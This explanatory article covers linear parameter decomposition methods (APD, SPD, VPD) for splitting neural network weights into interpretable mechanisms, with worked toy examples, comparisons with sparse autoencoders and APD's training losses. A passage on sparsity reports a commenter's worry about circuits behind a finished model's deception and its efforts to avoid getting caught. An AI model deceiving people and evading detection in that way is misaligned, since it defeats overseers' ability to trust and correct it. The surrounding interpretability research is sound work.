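# Linear Parameter Decomposition: Splitting Neural Network Weights into Interpretable Parts

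## What does it mean to decompose a network's weights?

Linear parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Each method splits the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, into a sum of simpler parts, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Researchers hope that each part is a mechanism, a piece of the learned computation that the network uses on some inputs and not on others. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these methods and named the family. Its running example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but deleting them should make no difference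 on an input unrelated to the sky.

### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps, most of which multiply a vector by a matrix. The entries of these matrices are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the vectors of numbers that pass from one step to the next, and they depend on the input. A weight matrix $W$ multiplies an incoming activation vector $x$ to produce $Wx$.

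The network applies a nonlinear function between matrices. The simplest common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a chain of matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. ReLU is also one reason some weights can have no effect when the network processes a given input. If they only make a negative number more negative, ReLU still turns it into zero.

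Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers process each token's vector separately, multiplying it by one matrix to get the inputs to a row of neurons, applying a nonlinearity to them, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the layers as communicating through a residual stream, the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in.

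The residual stream is narrow compared with the MLP layers that communicate through it. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the stream has 768 dimensions, while each of the four MLP layers has 3,072 neurons.

Networks can cope with such bottlenecks by superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions or computing more functions than there are neurons. A feature is a property of the input, and a network typically represents it as a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time,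 it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Because these directions are not perpendicular, one active feature looks like weak activity in others, which is called interference. If few features are active at once, the interference stays small and the ReLU can filter out much of it.

Superposition makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. Such a description would be perfectly accurate, as Braun and colleagues remark, but it would be needlessly long, and many of the neurons would respond to several unrelated things.

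### One long vector and its pieces

A network's weights, listed one matrix after another, form a single vector. This vector lies in parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. The network being studied, called the target model, is one point in this space. A parameter component is another vector in the same space, so it assigns a value to every weight, though most of the values may be zero. Because a component isn't confined to one neuron, attention head or layer, parameter space seems well suited to representing mechanisms that span several of them.

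The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is a product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, and its effect on an activation vector is

$$(uv^\top)x = u\,(v^\top x).$$

The bracket is a single number, which is large when $x$ points along $v$ and zero when $x$ is perpendicular to $v$. The matrix's output always lies along $u$. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes this as reading from one direction and writing to another. The later decomposition methods split individual weight matrices into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A parameter component is the sum of several subcomponents from different matrices, with zeros everywhere else.

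Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. As Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) stress in *Weights Read and Write Features*, the weights alone do not determine which of these sums matches what the network does. Linear parameter decomposition narrows the choice by ablation, which means removing a part, wholly or partly, to see whether the output changes. A partial ablation multiplies the part by a mask, a number between 0 and 1.

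Two better-established methods, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, decompose a network's activations. Both are forms of sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, where each learned unit is called a latent. It describes the inputs or outputs of a computation but doesn't divide the weights that perform it. A transcoder is a wide replacement for an MLP layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input with only a few latents active at a time. It imitates the layer using new weights, so it doesn't divide the layer's own weights either.

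### The definition

Write $\theta^*$ for the target model's weight vector and $f(x \mid \theta)$ for the output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$. Braun and colleagues first require that the components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ add up to the original weights:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

They also want most components to be inactive on any one input. A first attempt at saying so is to ask that a few components, summed, give the same output as the whole network:

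$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{c} s_c(x)\,P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*), \qquad s_c(x) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for only a small fraction of the $C$ components.

This is too weak. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each task the target model can do, with each expert the same shape as the target model. Let these experts be $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$, and let the last component be the remainder, $P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c<C} P_c$. The components then add up to the target model, and on each task a single one of them gives the right output. Yet the experts may have nothing to do with how the target model works inside.

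So the definition demands more. If a component really is inactive on an input, it should be possible to remove it, or part of it, in any combination with the other inactive ones:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{c} m_c\,P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for all masks } m_c \in [s_c(x), 1].$$

An active component has $s_c(x) = 1$ and must stay whole, while an inactive one can take any mask from 0 to 1. The collection of experts fails this test. If we keep the first expert and the leftover component and remove the rest, we get the target model minus all the other experts, and there is no reason to expect that model to work. A method is called linear parameter decomposition if its components approximately satisfy both the sum condition and this stricter ablation condition.

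"Linear" refers to the assumption that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space. Existing theoretical constructions for computing in superposition have this form, but Braun and colleagues say that whether large trained networks have it is an empirical question.

The components should have three properties. Parameter faithfulness is the sum condition, which the earlier papers call simply faithfulness. Minimality means that any one input needs as few components as possible. Simplicity means that each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, for instance by having low rank and spanning few layers. Without simplicity, the whole network could trivially count as one component, and every input would need exactly one. The properties can conflict, so in practice each method has to balance them. Bushnaq and colleagues list the strict ablation condition as a fourth property,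 mechanistic faithfulness, which requires every set of components that includes the causally important ones to reproduce the output.

Components with all these properties would be strong candidates for the network's mechanisms, and it is hard to say what else a mechanism could be. This assumes that non-toy networks have mechanisms, as the same paper concedes in a footnote.

### A network with six weights

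An example small enough to check by hand is a toy network of the kind just described, with three inputs, two hidden dimensions and no biases (the constants that most networks add after a matrix). It computes $\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W$ maps three numbers to two, and $W^\top$ maps those two back to an estimate of the original three. The three columns of $W$ have length 1 and point to the corners of a triangle. Representing three features in two dimensions like this is called superposition.

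As candidate components take the three columns, each in a matrix of its own with zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$. Each has rank one, since it reads from one input coordinate and writes to one direction in the hidden space. (When the network uses $W^\top$ on the way out, the two directions swap roles.)

Now switch on the first input alone, $x = (1, 0, 0)$. The hidden vector $Wx$ is the first column, $(1, 0)$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ compares it with each column in turn and gives $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The two negative numbers are interference, and the ReLU removes them. Here is what happens on this input when some of the columns are missing, both from $W$ and from $W^\top$:

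| Columns kept | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and third | (1, 0, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (1, −1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second and third | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Partially ablating the second and third columns also leaves the output unchanged. With masks $m_2$ and $m_3$ on those columns, the values before the ReLU are $(1, -m_2/2, -m_3/2)$, so the output is still $(1, 0, 0)$. Halving the first column cuts the output to a quarter, because that column is applied twice. On this input, then, the first component is needed and the other two are inactive in the strict sense. By symmetry, only the second column is needed on the second input, and only the third column on the third.

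Switching on all three inputs at once shows why the strict condition matters. The three columns sum to zero, so the hidden vector is zero and the output is $(0, 0, 0)$. A network with no components gives the same output, so under the weak criterion no component counts as active. But removing only the third column changes the output to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, and keeping only the first changes it to $(1, 0, 0)$. The components cancel each other, so all three should count as active, as they do under the strict condition. This case also shows how much the simple result for single inputs depends on sparsity.

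Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, could not have found the columns. Its read directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are its write directions, which means it yields no more parts than the rank of the matrix. The rank is at most the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, so $W$ has only two parts for three inputs. One valid choice of the two parts is the top row and the bottom row of $W$. The top row alone gives the right output for the first input. On the second input, where the right output is $(0, 1, 0)$, the top row alone gives $(0, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ and the bottom row alone gives $(0, \tfrac34, 0)$, so the network needs both. Other choices exist because the two singular values of $W$ are equal, but none has a third part.

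Braun and colleagues argue more generally that singular value decomposition cannot, even in principle, recover the mechanisms of a network in superposition. The remedy is to allow more rank-one parts than the rank of the matrix and to choose them by their effect on the network's output, taking its nonlinearities into account.

### From APD to VPD

Unlike the parts of the toy network, the parts of a trained language model aren't known beforehand. Three successive methods use gradient descent to try to find them. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released the first, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025 and tested it on toy models with known mechanisms. APD needed a lot of memory and compute because it stored every component as a full-size copy of the network's weights.

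Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) followed in June with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), which replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents and tested them with random ablations. This paper, too, reported results only on toy models.

Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD, because the earlier method was already called APD) followed in spring 2026. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* is dated 5 May. The same three researchers developed VPD with Oliver Clive-Griffin of Goodfire, the independent researcher Linda Linsefors, and three collaborators at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. VPD adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. It was the first of the three methods to decompose a whole language model, except for the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back.

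Work since then has tended to relax the definition so that the methods can be applied more widely. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the weights that matter for a chosen set of inputs and left the rest undivided. In September, Cao and colleagues applied a related method to a weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They left out the training terms that make the parts sum to the original weights and withstand independent ablation, so their method is not linear parameter decomposition under the strict definition.

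## Why decompose weights rather than activations?

Lee Sharkey did some of the early work on sparse autoencoders before he turned to weights. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, he said that he and others who worked with the autoencoders kept noticing problems with them, conceptual and eventually also practical. Lucius Bushnaq had meanwhile been thinking about a possible foundation for decomposing networks, and APD grew out of both lines of thought. If sparse dictionary learning has no serious problems, or if its users can fix them, there is much less reason to decompose weights.

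### Feature splitting

Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose its number of latents, and that choice affects which features it finds. With more latents, training can replace one broad latent with several that are each active in fewer contexts, which is called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a transcoder has a separate latent for every item in its training data and so memorises the data without finding any general pattern.

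A small example shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector, and a transcoder has to imitate it with one latent active at a time. The active latent outputs the part of the input that lies along its own direction. If four latents point north, east, south and west, an input pointing north-east is 45° from the nearest one, and the error is 71% of the input's length. With eight evenly spaced latents the worst error falls to 38%, and with 32 it falls to 10%. Adding latents keeps improving the transcoder, even though the layer only copies its input.

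Braun and colleagues make this argument for linear maps with any number of dimensions. Parameter components can't gain in the same way, they say, because the components have to add up to the original weights. If eight evenly spaced rank-one pieces are to add up to the copying map, each can have only a quarter of full strength, so one piece alone returns at most a quarter of the input. A single component that copies both dimensions does better. (The strict ablation condition is still needed to rule out a leftover component that absorbs any mismatch.)

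Splitting also makes circuit descriptions longer. With eight latents on each side of the copying layer, there are up to 64 connections, and with 32 on each side, there are up to 1,024. Braun and colleagues add that sparse dictionary learning gives no reason to expect few connections, since it limits only the number of active latents.

Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this in two ways. The first test moved latents from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace latents it already had, but others improved its performance, so the smaller autoencoder's list was incomplete. The second test trained another autoencoder on the directions that the large one had learned. Many of the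 large autoencoder's latents turned out to be combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder, so they could be divided further.

Recent work narrows this complaint without refuting it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders from different random starting points and found that many latents did not recur. But the stable latents carried most of what mattered for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of the text. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) matched each latent in a small dictionary with its nearest counterpart in a larger one. The match was nearly identical (a cosine similarity above 0.9) for over 80% of latents in early layers and for 55% to 65% in other layers.

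Results on synthetic data, where the true features are known, are more worrying for autoencoders. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) studies absorption, a relative of splitting. If one feature never occurs without another, an autoencoder may learn a single latent for their joint direction. Across 200 training runs, the autoencoders reconstructed their data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features or merged features in the expected way. The full experiment calls for 3,300 runs, and synthetic features may differ from a language model's, but the result is a clear warning against treating good reconstruction as evidence of the right dictionary.

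*C2R* (2026) adds a training term to reduce both splitting and absorption. In its tests on the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and at the eight-billion scale, the term did so without hurting reconstruction. Leask argues more modestly that an autoencoder may still be useful if its user picks a size that suits the task. That seems right for finding out whether a model represents a certain topic, but it helps less with finding out how many steps the model's algorithm has.

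### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately. Researchers can measure the effect by feeding the reconstruction back into the network and seeing how much worse the network predicts the next token. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of forum notes, Bushnaq expressed this drop in performance as lost training compute. He wrote that with a state-of-the-art autoencoder at a single layer of the residual stream, a language model usually does about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He extrapolated this estimate from scaling curves, which relate performance to training compute. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

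Bushnaq and colleagues cite a similar figure for GPT-4, which performed as if it had received 10% of its training compute when one layer used an autoencoder with 16 million latents. Their own decomposed model also performs like one trained with roughly a tenth of the compute when they keep only the causally important subcomponents, although they decomposed every layer rather than just one. So reconstruction error is a weak reason to decompose weights rather than activations, though it is a reason to want better decompositions of any kind.

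One response is to train the autoencoder end to end, so that it preserves the network's output as well as the activations at one layer. Braun worked on such autoencoders before APD. But some error may be unavoidable. Braun and colleagues argue that transcoders have some reconstruction error no matter how many latents they have, partly because they approximate one kind of nonlinear function with another.

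Better scores would not settle the matter either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality metrics and automatic explanations did not distinguish the trained models from the random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so latents that look interpretable there may reflect patterns in the text rather than the model's algorithm. The same concern applies to parameter decomposition whenever the evidence for a part is that a language model rates the examples that activate that part as coherent.

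### Feature geometry

A dictionary treats its latents as separate units, but their directions are related. In work that Braun and colleagues cite, the latent for Einstein pointed in a similar direction to latents for German things, physics and famous people. The dictionary contains these directions but no explanation of why they are similar. The copying layer has the same problem on a small scale, because its eight latents lie on a circle and listing them as separate units omits that arrangement.

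Braun and colleagues suggest that the Einstein latent points partly in the physics direction because the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction. If so, decomposing the weights should explain the geometry. This was still a conjecture, since the input features in their toy models were not related to each other the way Einstein and physics are.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a synthetic model that autoencoders can find the same low-dimensional subspace but different individual latents within it. A defender of autoencoders could therefore keep using them but interpret groups of latents as subspaces. This would describe more of the geometry, but not what the network uses it for.

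### Attention layers

Transcoders were made for MLP layers, and an equivalent for attention has been hard to find. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of attention over the tokens. Researchers usually study these heads one by one. But a behaviour may involve several heads, and a head may take part in several behaviours, so heads may be no better than neurons as units of analysis.

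Researchers have tried to adapt dictionary methods to attention. Sharkey and others worked on gated attention blocks, a kind of transcoder for attention layers, and on dictionaries for the matrices that determine which positions each head attends to. Other researchers have extended cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several later layers, so that their circuit diagrams include attention. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this extension still doesn't split an attention layer into functional units that several heads can share. A weight-based method needs no special version for attention, because an attention layer's matrices can be written as sums of rank-one pieces like any others. VPD's attention subcomponents usually span several heads.

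### Replacement models

The objection to dictionary methods that seems hardest to answer is that they replace a layer with a function from a different class. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it replaces, and often a different nonlinearity, so it may be able to compute things that the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that choosing a replacement with the same form as the network's computation requires knowing fairly well what that form is. If the choice is wrong, the transcoder may learn a different internal structure and still give similar outputs.

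They think this causes practical problems. An engineer can understand a transcoder latent without knowing which of the network's weights to change, and an explanation fitted to one kind of data may fail on another. These problems look easier to solve with parameter components, because any combination of components is a setting of the original network's weights.

The same authors credit activation-based methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent on the way to their outputs. The mismatch of form may matter little for that purpose, but it matters for explaining how the network computes one representation from another. VPD only partly explains this, since its diagrams estimate how strongly one part influenced another without giving the function that connects them.

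### What parameter space can hold

Training changes only a network's weights, so whatever the network has learned must be in them. Braun and colleagues conclude that weight space is the natural place to look for mechanisms, because gradient descent put them there.

In this space, the zero vector represents a network that does nothing, and the target model's vector represents everything that model does. A mechanism should lie somewhere in between. Braun and colleagues loosely take this to mean that its vector is shorter than the target model's and points at least partly in the same direction.

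Dividing the vector into single weights, the most obvious approach, works poorly for ordinary networks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a language-model pipeline that writes a short account of when a given weight matters and checks it on new data. It succeeded for only 5 to 9% of weights in ordinary dense models and 17 to 35% in models trained so that most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), which appears to be another version of the study, reports 12 to 31% for sparse models. Training for sparsity can therefore make single weights easier to interpret, but in the networks people already have, the useful directions in parameter space probably combine many weights.

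A vector in parameter space can combine weights from different neurons, heads and layers. There can be more such vectors than neurons, although Braun and colleagues expect the number of mechanisms to stay below roughly the number of weights. The number of latents in a sparse dictionary has no comparable limit. A component can also have a rank above one, which lets it act on several dimensions. If a network represented the days of the week as points on a circle, a single component could rotate the circle to get from one day to the next, whereas a dictionary might need a latent for each day.

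Braun and colleagues also hope to use mechanisms to clarify the concept of a feature, which researchers use constantly but struggle to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If a feature has to be interpretable, the definition excludes concepts that humans don't have yet. Another proposal is that a property is a feature if a large enough network would reliably have a neuron for it, but this defines one network's features by reference to another network. Braun and colleagues suggest that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" then counts only if the network has a mechanism specifically for it. This is an improvement only if one can define a mechanism without mentioning features.

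### The shortest description

The definition of a mechanism rests on the minimum description length principle, the idea that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the description must specify which parts of the network are at work on an input. Suppose there are $C$ components and it takes $\alpha$ bits to record how strongly one of them influenced the output. A complete list takes $C\alpha$ bits. If most of the influences are zero, it is shorter to list only the active components, using $\log_2 C$ bits to name each one and $\alpha$ bits to record its strength. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per strength, the complete list takes 8,192 bits. If ten components are active, the short list takes $10 \times (10 + 8) = 180$ bits.

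This assumes that every component has rank one and sits in a single matrix. A larger component is like several rank-one pieces that share a name, so Braun and colleagues charge it for one name and for as many strengths as it has ranks:

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in matrix $l$. Making the first term small means using few components on each input, which is minimality. Making the second small means using components of low rank in few matrices, which is simplicity. Parameter faithfulness enters as a separate requirement. Without it, the shortest description might describe some other network with the same outputs.

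The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one mechanism. In the numerical example, two separate pieces take 36 bits when both are active and 18 when only one is. Merged into a single component of rank two, they take 26 bits in either case. Merging therefore saves bits on average if both are active on more than about 44% of the inputs that use either. In general the threshold is $\alpha / (\alpha + \log_2 C)$, so a large $\alpha$ keeps the pieces separate, while setting $\alpha$ to zero would merge the whole network into one component. The number of mechanisms thus depends on the choice of $\alpha$, which is awkward for such a basic quantity.

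As Sharkey told Filan, sparse autoencoders can also be seen as a way of describing a set of activations in as few bits as possible, so description length can't by itself justify decomposing weights instead. The reason to prefer parameter decomposition is that it describes the weights, which gets closer to the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation a network performs on an input, and they admit that a short description of the weights it uses is only a proxy for that. Weights that are simple to describe can still perform a complicated computation. For example, a rank-one piece of an MLP's first matrix can send the same number, scaled differently, to thousands of neurons, and a rank-one piece of the second matrix can add up their outputs. If the neurons have different biases, these two pieces can together compute a function with thousands of bends. Bushnaq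 and colleagues say that the field has no principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and that their own penalties may well not be the best ones.

### Do networks have mechanisms of this kind?

All of this assumes that a network has separate mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues say they take modularity for granted, meaning that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Without modularity, no method could split the network into separate functional units.

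Filan asked Sharkey whether a network has one true decomposition or whether researchers are looking for the nicest description. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even for a toy network built by hand, the "true" explanation might be the one its designer had in mind, preferable to others because it uses fewer or simpler parts. On this view, researchers are looking for the shortest description, which need not match any further fact about the network. That would still be respectable science, but it would make it harder to argue that a dictionary method has found the wrong units, because a critic would have to show that its description is longer or predicts worse.

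Linear parameter decomposition also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights. Their effects on the output needn't add up, and usually won't because of the network's nonlinearities. Braun and colleagues tested this assumption by removing random combinations of inactive components from a toy model that computes more functions than it has neurons, and the outputs changed little. In VPD's language model, random ablations do limited damage, but ablations chosen to be harmful can change the output drastically. This could mean that the model's mechanisms don't add up neatly or that the decomposition's training hasn't found them, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

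Another assumption is sparse use, meaning that any one input needs only a few mechanisms. Of the about 10,000 subcomponents in use in VPD's decomposition, an average of 205, or about 2%, are causally important at any one token. This looks encouraging, but the training rewards low numbers, which makes the decomposed model's predictions worse, so the 2% isn't a reliable measure of how sparse the original computation is.

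In an online discussion of VPD, a commenter doubted that transformers are sparse enough for the method. The commenter understood VPD's components to be designed to matter on only a small share of tokens, but thought the circuits most worth understanding are probably useful on many. The commenter's examples were circuits for steering a story towards a happy ending and for a deceptive character's efforts to avoid getting caught. These might be fairly rare in pretraining text, but they would be active much more often if they caused alarming deception in a finished model. The commenter accepted that small transformers might have satisfying sparse explanations, because the world they model probably has them.

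One author replied that the method can find parts that matter on almost every token. VPD captures the general tendency to attend to the previous token with two subcomponents, each causally important on more than 96% of tokens. The author conceded that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to tell apart if all of them were used on every token. Circuits that are sometimes idle should be separable in theory, unless they are perfectly correlated, because separating them lowers the training loss. But the author didn't know whether the current method could separate very frequently active circuits in practice.

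That exception follows from the description-length principle, which treats circuits that always run together as one mechanism. The principle can also merge unrelated circuits just because they run often. Suppose two unrelated circuits each run on 90% of inputs. Both run on about 82% of the inputs that use either, well above the 44% threshold in the earlier example, so the shortest code would join them. Raising $\alpha$ would keep them apart, but might also break up mechanisms that belong together. Better optimisation may therefore not be enough to separate circuits that are almost always on, because the objective does little to favour separating them.

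## How did the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, work?

APD starts from randomly initialised parameter components and trains them by gradient descent, while the target model's weights stay fixed. The strict ablation condition is the hardest requirement to train for. Checking it directly would require running the network once for every combination of removed components, and 100 components have about $10^{30}$ combinations. APD instead uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output, keeps the components with the largest estimates, and trains those few to reproduce the output by themselves.

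### Estimating each component's effect

Each training step begins with a run of the target model on a batch of inputs. A backward pass for each output $f_o$ then gives its gradient, which is the rate at which that output changes with each weight. The inner product of this gradient with a component estimates how much the output would change if the component were missing. Braun and colleagues combine the estimates for all $d$ outputs into one number, the component's attribution:

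$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{w}\frac{\partial f_o(x \mid \theta^*)}{\partial \theta_w}\,P_{c,w}\Big)^2},$$

where $w$ runs over all the weights. Squaring stops a positive effect on one output from cancelling a negative effect on another.

In the six-weight network described earlier, with only the first input on, the first column gets an attribution of $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15, and the other two columns get zero. This ranks the columns correctly but overstates the first column's effect. The inner product for the first output is 2, but removing the column lowers that output by only 1, from 1 to 0. The network applies the column twice, so the output depends on the column's square, and a straight-line estimate is double the actual change.

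Gradients can also miss a component altogether. Suppose one component adds 0.9 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1. The total is −0.1, so the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the weights make no difference. Both components get an attribution of zero, yet removing the second would raise the neuron's output to 0.9. Sharkey gave Filan a similar example from attention. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the weights barely affect it, but a full ablation might affect it more. Sharkey said his team was keen to replace gradient attributions.

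### Choosing the components and training them

APD next decides which components count as active, using batch top-k. It ranks all the attributions in a batch of $B$ inputs and keeps the $k \times B$ largest. $k$ is therefore the average number of active components per input, and some inputs can have more than others. The smallest toy model uses 2,048 inputs and $k = 0.211$, so APD keeps 432 attributions, or about one for every five inputs.

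For each input, APD adds up the chosen components and runs the network again with only those weights. The minimality loss is the distance $D$ between the two outputs, for instance the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x) = D\Big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f\big(x \,\big|\, \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big)\Big),$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the chosen components and 0 for the rest. Despite its name, this loss doesn't count components, since $k$ already fixes their number. It trains the chosen ones to do the whole job. As they improve, their attributions on similar inputs should rise, and APD becomes more likely to choose them again. Sharkey described what this does when two components each hold part of the weights for one feature. One of them will usually have a slightly higher attribution, so APD picks it and trains it to do more, and over many steps it takes over.

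Filan wondered what prevents redundancy. APD might use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and components 2, 4 and 6 on another, although the network processes both inputs in the same way. The top-k step would then strengthen both sets. The answer he and Sharkey settled on was that training pulls both sets towards the same parts of the network, so they merge. This relies on the network's having such parts in the first place. The faithfulness loss should help too, because two full copies of a mechanism would add up to twice the weights that the network has:

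$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_{w}\Big(\theta^*_w - \sum_{c} P_{c,w}\Big)^2.$$

Components might still produce the right output through different computations from the target model's. For some of their toy models, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the chosen components to match the target model's activations inside the MLP layers. But according to theories of computation in superposition, unused components add noise to a neuron's input, which the nonlinearity then removes. The chosen components shouldn't have to reproduce that noise, and Braun and colleagues leave open how closely the activations should match.

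### The Schatten norm

The simplicity loss should penalise the total rank of the active components. But rank only takes whole-number values, so gradient descent can't lower it gradually. APD uses the singular values instead. These are the sizes of the rank-one parts that singular value decomposition gives, and a matrix's rank is the number of them that aren't zero. The loss raises each singular value to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 and adds up the results:

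$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p},$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. For a single matrix, this sum is the $p$-th power of its Schatten norm. If $p$ is close to zero, every nonzero singular value contributes about 1 and the sum is close to the rank. Braun and colleagues used values of 0.9 and 1, which are a long way from that limit but still favour low rank. Take two matrices whose squared entries each add up to 1, and let $p$ be 0.9. If one has rank one, it costs 1. If the other has two equal singular values, it costs about 1.46.

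A component adds to this penalty only on inputs where it is active. Keeping two mechanisms separate therefore lowers the penalty if the network rarely needs both at once, as in the description-length formula.

Unlike rank, the Schatten norm also falls when a component is scaled down. A 10% reduction lowers the penalty by about 9%, so the loss favors components that are too small.

Calculating singular values for every component at every step would be slow, so APD stores each component's matrices as sums of outer products $u_m v_m^\top$ and uses the product of the two vectors' lengths in place of the singular value. The full training loss is the sum of the three losses, with the minimality loss weighted by $\beta$ and the simplicity loss by $\alpha$. APD treats the network's biases as a single component that is always active.

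### Recovering features from superposition

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. These were the main settings:

| | Superposition, small | Superposition, large | Compressed computation | Two-layer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 5 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Bottleneck | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 50 neurons | 25 + 25 neurons |
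| Average features active per input | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Components active per input ($k$) | 0.211 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Weight on minimality ($\beta$) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on simplicity ($\alpha$) | 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 7 |

The two superposition models have the same form as the six-weight example, but with trained weights and added biases. They are trained to reproduce sparse input features after passing them through a narrow hidden layer. The expected components are again the columns of the weight matrix $W$, one per feature.

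To score the result, Braun and colleagues took each column of $W$ and found the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the large one, equivalent to angles of about 4° and 5°. The lengths matched less well. On average, the component's column was 0.893 times as long as the original in the small model and 0.935 times as long in the large one.

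Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage. The components still added up to $W$, so whatever was missing from one component must have been in others. Braun and colleagues suspect that a trade-off between the minimality and simplicity losses causes shrinkage, and that interference makes it worse. The target model's outputs contain some noise from overlapping features, and a component can reproduce part of that noise by including a little of other features' columns.

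The two scores are weak evidence that APD separated the columns. Each score compares a column of $W$ with a single column of a component and isn't affected by whatever else the component contains. If the undivided network counted as one component, it would score a perfect 1 on both measures. Plots of the small model's components are better evidence, because each component's plot shows a single feature.

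Getting this result in the small model was difficult. Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the sum of the components rather than from the target model, a change that did not help elsewhere. Sharkey attributed the difficulty to vectors having little room to move past each other during training in two dimensions. He described the larger model as easier but still pretty hard.

### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

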